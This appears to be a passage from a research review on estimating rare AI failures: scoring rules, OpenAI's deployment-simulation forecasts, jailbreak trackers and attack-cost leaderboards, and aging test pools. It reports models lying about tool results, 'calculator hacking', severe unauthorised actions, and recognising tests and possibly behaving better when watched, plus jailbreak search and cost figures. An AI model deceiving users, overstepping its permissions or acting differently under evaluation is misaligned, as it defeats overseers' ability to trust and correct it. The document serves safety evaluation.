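Choosing among these methods requires scoring them on events with known probabilities, and the obvious scores work badly. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and one method estimates zero while another estimates three in a million. The estimate of zero has a quarter of the squared error, even though it misses the risk entirely. Error on a logarithmic scale treats large and small probabilities alike, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero, so a single zero makes the average useless.

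Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more the score penalizes underestimating a risk than overestimating it. With α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high get practically the same penalty. With α = 2 and a negligible ε, the low estimate gets 4.8 times the penalty of the high one, and 26 times if both are off by a factor of 100. The score is also "proper", which means that an honest estimate has the smallest expected penalty. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by a weight that depends on the true probability, so that the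 same relative error counts about equally at one in 100,000 and at one in a billion.

Parulekar and Liu compared four estimators on models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make a given token the model's most probable next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Two methods that searched for inputs that produced this result often found none and returned zero. An older method based on the models' internal activations tended to overestimate the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but its estimates varied more.

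The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the models and about equally well on the third. With α = 2, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate, which helped it avoid the heavier penalty for underestimates. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. For ranking two models, overestimating is no advantage unless the method overestimates both by a similar amount.

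The smallest "true" probabilities in this experiment are themselves uncertain, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, among which a one-in-a-billion event would appear only about four times. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the noisiest values and found that their method's advantage was concentrated among the rare events.

A single good estimate is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, because an importance-sampling estimator can look accurate in a hundred runs and then return a value a thousand times too high in the next. Yang and colleagues therefore reported the 95th percentile of the error across repeated runs, counting an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong. By this measure, their method was typically off by a factor of about 15 for the rarest events on GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate.

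### Obstacles to using these methods on frontier models

The methods that reach the rarest events need the most access to the model, and researchers have checked them on the least realistic events.

| Study | Source of rarity | Access needed | Rarest events checked | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Inputs | Responses | About 1 in 6,000 | Wrong arithmetic |
| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | Responses | Within reach of direct sampling | Overlong or repetitive text |
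| Jones and colleagues | Inputs | Token probabilities, or many responses per query | Worst of 90,000 queries | Set sentences, keywords, multiple-choice answers |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | Harmful, flattering or false responses |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses | Model weights | About 1 in a billion | Chosen words, profanity |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Internal activations | About 1 in a billion | A chosen next token |

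A developer has full access to its own models, so it could use any of these methods. Outside testers of a closed model usually can't make an altered copy, so they are limited to methods that need only the model's responses. Those methods require either that failures cluster or that responses can be scored on a scale of severity. An outside tester could check a developer's estimate by direct sampling, but only for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

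Better sampling also doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's responses, including safe ones it flags by mistake. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring whether a word appears, which a computer can check without error. To correct the judge's mistakes about harmful responses, people would have to review a sample of the flagged responses, and an altered copy of the model produces many more of these than the original does.

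Long outputs are another obstacle, particularly for AI agents. The weight on each sampled response is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the original model and the altered copy compound. If every ratio were 1.01, the weight would be 1.6 after 50 tokens, the longest continuation that Yang and colleagues tested, and about 4 × 10²¹ after 5,000. In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but the weights still tend to become more uneven as the text gets longer. Angell and colleagues tested full responses, but only to single requests and only from models that don't reason at length first. They describe how to extend their method to conversations, which would also require a simulated user that behaves like a real one.

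## Forecasts checked against real use after release

A developer can more simply estimate a failure rate for ordinary use by testing the new model on past user conversations. OpenAI used this method before several releases in 2026. For one of them, it also measured the same rates after release, which allowed a public check of its forecasts.

### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in real use. The researchers take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge (GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort) checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list, and the share of replies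 it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge reads real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the evaluator doesn't have to guess how common each kind of input is.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's result.

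Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They kept the same list of behaviours, measurement window (days 7 to 21 after release), scoring rule and statistical tests. The main results come from the April forecasts, which were made after the model was in use.

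### Forecasting from a pool of past failures

Williams and colleagues mainly compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, their name for OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a pool of conversations that earlier models handled badly. The comparison covers nine of the content categories. They checked whether each method correctly predicted that a category would become more or less common from one model to the next. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

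A ceiling effect accounts for half of the pool's six misses. All four models scored 100% on the pool's extremism prompts, so the pool predicted no change three times, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. The simulation got all three right, but perhaps partly by luck, because its extremism forecasts were only around 1 in 100,000. In samples of about 200,000 conversations, each prediction probably rested on a difference of one flagged reply. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the pool in seven.

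A pool of difficult prompts can rank models correctly if a new model improves or worsens on all kinds of requests together, but it can rank them wrongly if the new model fails on different kinds. Suppose a model fails on 40 requests in a million, all of one kind, and the developer fills the pool with requests of that kind. The next model fails on half as many of them, but it also fails on 60 other requests in a million, all of a new kind. The failure rate on the pool halves even though the failure rate in real use doubles, from 40 to 80 in a million.

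The pool also exaggerates. GPT-5.1 failed 29.4% of the harassment prompts, but the judge flagged only 0.07% of its replies in real use, about 400 times less. To turn the pool's failure rates into forecasts anyway, Williams and colleagues fitted, for each category,

ln(real rate) = α ln(pool failure rate) + β

to the three earlier models. That is two unknowns from three points, and it can fail badly. On non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt in the pool, and the fitted line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, hardly lower than GPT-5.2's.

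The simulation's forecasts were closer than the pool's in six of the nine categories. The registered test gave p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the pool's estimates after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts they had registered before the release, the same test gave p = 0.13.

### Assuming that nothing changes

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This forecast can't predict a change, but the simulation was no more accurate overall. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

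| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's great success was lying about tools, which more than tripled almost exactly as predicted. Its forecasts were closer than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours. But the registered score, averaged over the behaviours, was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation is better). For a forecast p and an observed rate q, that score is

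−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

which measures how surprising the outcome was under the forecast. Errors on common behaviours cost the most. The loss on fabricated facts cancelled the gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking did most of the rest.

The simulation predicted the real rate better than the old rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change that much.

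Two other figures are weaker evidence for the simulation than they appear. Across the three forecast models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

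The large errors were also of the dangerous kind. The simulation was off by more than a factor of two on five behaviours, and it underestimated all five.

### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become about six times rarer with GPT-5.4. Instead it became three times as common, which made the real rate 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain the difference, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 probably came from about three flagged replies, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

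To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to real GPT-5.4 conversations. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of changes in the conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old GPT-5.2 conversations with its simulated replies in new ones. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

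The researchers blame the error mainly on generating replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. This is fairly good news, because a developer can fix its own software but can't stop users from changing.

Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, servers and databases, and the developer can't restore all of these to their state on the day of the original conversation. Running an untested model on live systems is also unsafe, since the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

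The researchers measured realism by showing a judge the real and the simulated continuation of a session and asking which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the tool simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. They had tuned the simulator and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds. In later system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%.

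### Telling a test from real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as a test or real use. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is being graded or overseen.

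| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, and the separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests. Conventional tests are recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations mistaken for tests were mostly people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models also mention being tested when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly.

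These results cover one model answering its own users' conversations. The September system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a less reassuring result for internal coding tasks. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of them, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra's rate was about 13 times that of the original sessions, but those came from a mix of models, so some of the gap may reflect Astra rather than the simulation.

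On those tasks, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be chance. Astra received 53% fewer flags across all the tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out those where either model had voiced a suspicion. This is some evidence that Astra wasn't behaving well only because it thought it was being watched, but the check can't catch suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

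### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's logs, but they could replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three of their models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When comparing two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

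Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For the misalignment categories, hiding it from the judge raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. So an outsider could get a rough idea of which failures are common, but probably couldn't tell whether a new model is slightly safer than the last. Nobody knows yet how well WildChat works for coding agents or for other companies' models, whose users may ask for different things.

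### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI first published forecasts of this kind in March, as a pilot in the system card for GPT-5.4. That card's estimate for harassment amounts to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 63.4. The improved simulation forecast 36.5, which was further off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, forecast 56 per 100,000 for harassment and described the method as experimental, with "significant biases".

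In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. But the card found no significant difference between the two models in this category. The drop must come mostly from changes in the method or the traffic, so comparing the two cards would suggest a large improvement that probably never happened.

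OpenAI handled this by simulating both models with the same set-up and forecasting only the change between them. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance. It also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 itself, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

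The card says the April forecasts for GPT-5.5 can't be fairly checked because the simulation has changed too much. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority. The chapters on model safety and alignment in the September card for GPT-6 Astra don't report how the July forecasts turned out, and their only new forecast concerns OpenAI's internal coding work. In one informal check, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 in internal use, and OpenAI's monitoring then found an increase similar to the one predicted.

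The study has received little independent scrutiny so far. The Decoder reported that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", but omitted the condition that the rate had to change by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI ran the study itself, and an outsider would need its private logs to repeat it.

An outsider would also want to check the judge, GPT-5. The "real" rates are the shares of real replies that GPT-5 flagged, so a forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while both are wrong in the same way. OpenAI says its judge for fabricated facts, one of the most frequently flagged behaviours, raises many false alarms.

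### How many conversations a rare failure needs

OpenAI states that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The arithmetic is the same as for any random sample. The last column uses 200,000 conversations, about as many as Williams and colleagues had from GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4.

| True failure rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Conversations for a relative error of 20% | Failures expected in 200,000 |
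|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 million | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 million | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 million | 0.02 |

A developer comparing two models needs even more conversations, about 2.4 million for each model, to have an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 100,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million replies would almost certainly be absent from the study's 1.3 million conversations, but it would happen about 100 times in every billion replies.

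The method can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, subject to the same limit. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations, found no new kind of misalignment, and concluded that none occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that their search never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more, and the only evidence for that comes from one fairly common behaviour.

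Even with a larger sample, the study could miss serious misuse because it left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business and developer accounts, and everyone who had opted out of having their data used. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to be in one of those groups. The simulation also generates only one reply to a conversation with an older model, so it could miss harm that would develop over many turns with the new model, although simulating more turns made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

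Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to find rarer failures. They concede that this won't help if the danger comes from something only the new model can do, because users of the old model may never have asked for it.

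## Attackers who search for the prompt that fails

Evaluators can estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use by replaying old conversations. An attacker, however, keeps trying until something works or the time and money run out, so the risk from attackers depends less on the average failure rate than on the chance that a search of a given size will succeed.

### Search against random sampling

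A failure rate averages f(x), the chance of an unsafe response to input x, over everything that users send. An attacker sends a chosen series of prompts, x₁ to xₙ, and the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − [1 − f(x₁)] × [1 − f(x₂)] × … × [1 − f(xₙ)]

The formula has no term for how common each prompt is in real use. The attacker can also choose each prompt after seeing the responses to earlier ones.

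Suppose a model fails on exactly one of a million prompts. A tester who draws 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If each response revealed which half of the remaining prompts contained the failing one, an attacker would need only 20 attempts. Real responses reveal less, but any feedback shortens the search. Sometimes an attacker barely needs to search. In an experiment by Angell and colleagues, even harmless rewording raised one request's failure rate from about one in a million to 19%.

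Finding no failures in random testing puts no limit on how often an attacker can succeed. A model could pass 300,000 ordinary prompts and still fail every time on thousands of others. Researchers therefore use jailbreaks to test a model's worst case, as *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) explains.

### Fifty attempts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. As safety scores, these would be 98.6% and 94.3%, both near the ceiling.

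If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one break would grow as this table shows. The first row uses the lowest rate in Gray Swan's latest contest.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The two models look very different at 50 attempts, but both are almost certain to break at 200, so this measure can also saturate, though at the unsafe end.

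Real attempts aren't independent, which can raise or lower these figures. Differences in skill between attackers lower them. Suppose a fifth of attackers succeed on 7% of attempts and the rest never do. The average is still 1.4% per attempt, but only 19% of attackers succeed within 50 attempts, instead of 51%.

Learning from failed attempts raises an attacker's odds of success. If an attacker starts with a 1.4% chance and gains a tenth of a percentage point with every failure, the chance of success within 50 attempts is 86%. Sharing raises the odds further, because an attacker who already has a working method may need only one attempt. The figure that assumes independent attempts is therefore probably too high for a typical person who tries casually and too low for a skilled person who persists.

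Gray Swan's contest figures show how unevenly successful attacks can be spread among attackers. In a tally covering 26 models, 4,508 red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. At that rate, anyone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The red teamers averaged over 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke a model. Differences in skill may not fully explain this gap, since many of the others may have given up after a few messages.

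Developers can also change an attacker's odds during a search. They can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). But if they have published the model's weights, they can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded, as *Security Stress Test* points out.

### Attacks from paid contests

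Gray Swan is an AI security company, so it has a commercial interest in the problem its tracker measures. It gets its attacks from public contests where people try to break anonymised models for money. The company relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

This design delays saturation because Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them, and because each contest supplies new attacks. Its latest contest ran from November 16 to 27 and covered 24 models. The break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so every model was broken at least once.

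The number of attempts also makes small differences between models easier to detect. The 5.7 million attempts average about 220,000 per model, so a model with a 0.3% break rate would produce around 660 breaks. On a 500-item test, it would most likely produce one or two. The contest figure is less precise than 660 independent failures would be, because a small group of people caused all the breaks, but it still separates models near the ceiling far better than the 500-item test does.

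Comparing one contest with another is harder. The prizes, tasks and crowd all change, and sometimes the unit of measurement does too. The November contest counts breaks per attempt, but an earlier one, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, counted breaks per chat. Two models joined that earlier contest late and got fewer attempts. One of them, an anonymous model called Orion, had a break rate of 4.64% over 35,350 chats, compared with 4.75% over 63,831 chats for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Orion's attackers had less time to learn its weaknesses but more practice on other models, so it's unclear which model had the easier test. Gray Swan cautions that the overall rate doesn't fully capture a model's security.

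Keeping the items private also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks are varied or the verdicts correct. Outside checks matter here because Gray Swan seems to be testing at least one model that carries its own name. The tracker's list of updates includes results for a "Gray Swan Cygnet" version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### What a reliable break costs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much an attacker would have to spend. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled attacks from 67 mostly public techniques and tested them in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one area.

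They tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on each model, then 500 that an experienced red teamer had put together. These are the results from July 2026 for each developer's flagship model:

| Model | Reliable breaks, 1,000 random attacks | Reliable breaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost per break, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
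| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's attacks succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so random testing would have greatly understated what a skilled attacker could do. It would still have identified the right weak spots, because random attacks and the expert's attacks did best in nearly the same areas (rank correlation 0.93).

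The average cost is total spending divided by the number of breaks found. An attacker needs only one break, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first:

expected cost = price per trial × trials per attack × attacks tried per reliable break × overlap correction

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries each attack 8 times and runs the full 103 trials only if at least half of the 8 succeed. If 5% of attacks pass this first check, the attacker runs about 13 trials per attack on average. Without the check, the estimated cost of breaking Grok in the chemical area rises from $102 to $719.

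The overlap correction raises the estimated effort for an attacker when the working attacks are variations on one idea. This adjustment is debatable, because a random search finds ten similar working attacks as quickly as ten different ones. Overlap may be a better indicator of how easily the developer could fix the problem.

The dollar figures depend heavily on such choices. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber area as $24, while the expected cost of the first break is $206. According to the post, $58 was also enough for an attack that worked in every area, but Timm and colleagues found no reliable break on Grok 4.5 in biology. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting they tried.

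The test still has a ceiling, even though a price, unlike a percentage, has no maximum. For models with no reliable break, Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to the failed attacks and get a lower bound of $14,200. Twice as many failed attacks would double this bound, even if the models stayed the same. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore tie at the top, though one could be far harder to break than the other. The bound is also on the average cost of a random search, so if that average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent a tenth of it would have about a 10% chance of succeeding.

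The judge probably makes the models look safer than they are. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as reliable. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect attack would typically fall below that threshold. The misses are probably not spread evenly, because ten expert attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. Still, the lack of reliable attacks in biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

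Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. They also didn't test agents or check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The price covers model usage by someone who already has FAR.AI's software, but not the labour of building that software. FAR.AI doesn't profit from the ranking, but it wants governments to adopt the minimum standard it published with the ranking.

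Expert time is another measure of the effort an attack takes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse requests. He reports that robustness varies a lot between developers and between kinds of harm, and credits the large improvements to targeted investment rather than to more capable models. All the systems remained vulnerable. Measuring hours accounts for the skill and labour that FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out, but the result depends on who is attacking, and experts are too scarce to repeat the test many times.

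### Harmless requests in the same score

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and the providers that host them, launched a Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future*. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. It draws on four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attack techniques.

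A model can't reach the top of this index by refusing everything. Since gains on one half tend to lower the score on the other, the combined score should take longer to saturate than a refusal rate. It still has a maximum, and some models already do well on both halves. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a safety benchmark called WildGuardTest from another of its indexes in November because of its "high saturation". It also raised the share of private data in that index from 25% to 45%.

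The way a test counts blocked prompts can affect the score as much as the model does. The index includes a version of FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale. On its own leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero and doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A provider whose filter blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which may count blocks differently.

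The Safety Index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, and defers more sophisticated attacks and malicious tool use to future versions. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety filters and closed models through their developers' own services, so a gap between the two groups partly reflects the filters. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both release their own models. Gray Swan and Scale are among the supporting partners.

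### What item response theory can still do

Item response theory can describe attacks that stay fixed. An evaluator could treat each pairing of a request with an attack as one item and split its difficulty into two parts:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b − s)))

Here b is the difficulty of the plain request and s is the strength of the attack. With enough results from earlier models, the evaluator could estimate s for every attack in a library and test a new model on only the informative attacks.

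Attacks of known strength would also supply the hard items that saturated tests lack. The original HarmBench combined its requests with 16 attack methods, but the version in HELM Safety sends the requests without them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists that version as saturated, and one of the 81 models tested gave the same result on every item.

However, one number per attack may not be enough. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques helped across models and areas, while the effect of others varied by model or area. For the techniques whose effect varied, s would have to depend on the model, and the evaluator couldn't reuse it for a new model.

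A newly invented attack has no estimated strength. The evaluator can run it on older models to get one, but an attack developed against a particular model may not work on the others. More fundamentally, the attacker is looking for the largest s that anyone can find, and a library of known attacks puts no upper limit on that. A high θ therefore means only that a model resists the attacks in the library.

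Contest organisers could use the same formula to rate red teamers, with s standing for their skill. This would make comparisons fairer for models that joined late or faced stronger red teamers, much as chess ratings account for the strength of a player's opponents. The ratings would need frequent updates, because red teamers learn and developers fix weaknesses during a contest.

### Which measure suits which decision

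An average break rate is useful to a developer checking whether a new version is easier to break than the last, or to a customer choosing between two models. The attacks have to be the same for both models, or at least equally strong. The average also suits harms that add up case by case, such as abusive messages, where halving the rate roughly halves the damage.

When attackers want help with a weapon that could kill thousands, even one success may be too many, and an average success rate hides it. A developer deciding whether safeguards are good enough to release a dangerous capability needs to know whether a determined team can find a reliable way around them. No test can establish the true worst case, so a result means little unless it is reported with how many people searched, for how long, and with what access to the model.

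Knowing what a break costs is useful when attackers have alternatives. Raising the cost from $100 to $10,000 will deter a curious teenager but perhaps not a government, and a developer can weigh the expense of better safeguards against the attackers they would stop. FAR.AI argues that attackers will shop around, so the public's protection depends on the most weakly defended model they can reach. If so, making the best-defended model ten times more expensive to break would do little for public safety while an equally capable model can be broken for $58.

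## Question pools that age and models that adapt to the test

Calibrated test items become less useful over time, much as a library of known attacks does when developers train their models to resist it. An item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on the models used to calibrate it, so they can shift when developers train on that item or similar ones, or when new models fail for different reasons than old ones did. If outdated items are replaced, scores on the new pool aren't automatically on the same scale as scores on the old one.

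### An item that gets easier for one developer

Suppose a test has 20 items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. Developers A and B each have a model with a true ability of 0, so each model passes half the items on average. One item then leaks, and A trains on it. The item's difficulty falls to −2 for A's model only, and that model now passes it 95% of the time. The evaluator still assumes a difficulty of 0 and estimates the ability of A's model at 0.06 on average.

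If five items leak, A's model passes about 12.3 of the 20 and its estimated ability rises to 0.31, although it behaves no better on the other 15. That increase is about one standard error, so a careful reader might attribute it to chance. A longer test makes this false advantage look well established. If 50 of 200 items leak, the bias is still 0.31 but the standard error is only 0.09.

Recalibrating on both developers' models spreads the error across all the models instead of removing it. If half of the calibrating models come from A, the leaked items will appear to have a difficulty of about −1 and a discrimination of about 1, because the evaluator has fitted one flat curve to two groups. The estimates are then roughly 0.1 too high for A's models and roughly 0.1 too low for everyone else's.

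An evaluator can find such items by comparing pass rates on each item between different developers' models of matched ability, as Stewart and colleagues did on HarmBench. This works only while most items are unaffected. If every item became easier for A's models by the same amount, their answers would be indistinguishable from those of a more able model. Keeping the pool private prevents direct leaks, but the survey of 60 benchmarks found no visible effect of privacy on saturation.

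### Predicting the scores of stronger models

Item properties estimated from older models can also mislead when applied to new ones, even if no questions have leaked. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this matters for short tests by comparing 11 ways of predicting a model's full score from 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the easier setting, they calibrated the methods on a random three-quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the harder one, they calibrated on the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error for five of the methods, in percentage points.

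| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| IRT combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The plain average doesn't use older models, so it works equally well in both settings. The regression does badly on stronger models because it was fitted only to low-scoring ones. The two IRT methods, both from *tinyBenchmarks*, lose less accuracy, going from clearly better than a random sample to slightly worse. With 200 items they fall further behind the random sample, by 17% and 40% on average, because a larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't fix item curves that are wrong for the new model.

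AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that still beat the plain average overall. It predicts the new model's result on every item from older models' results, then uses the predictions only to adjust for a sample that happened to be unusually easy or hard:

estimate = sample pass rate + share of items not sampled × (predicted pass rate on the rest − predicted pass rate on the sample)

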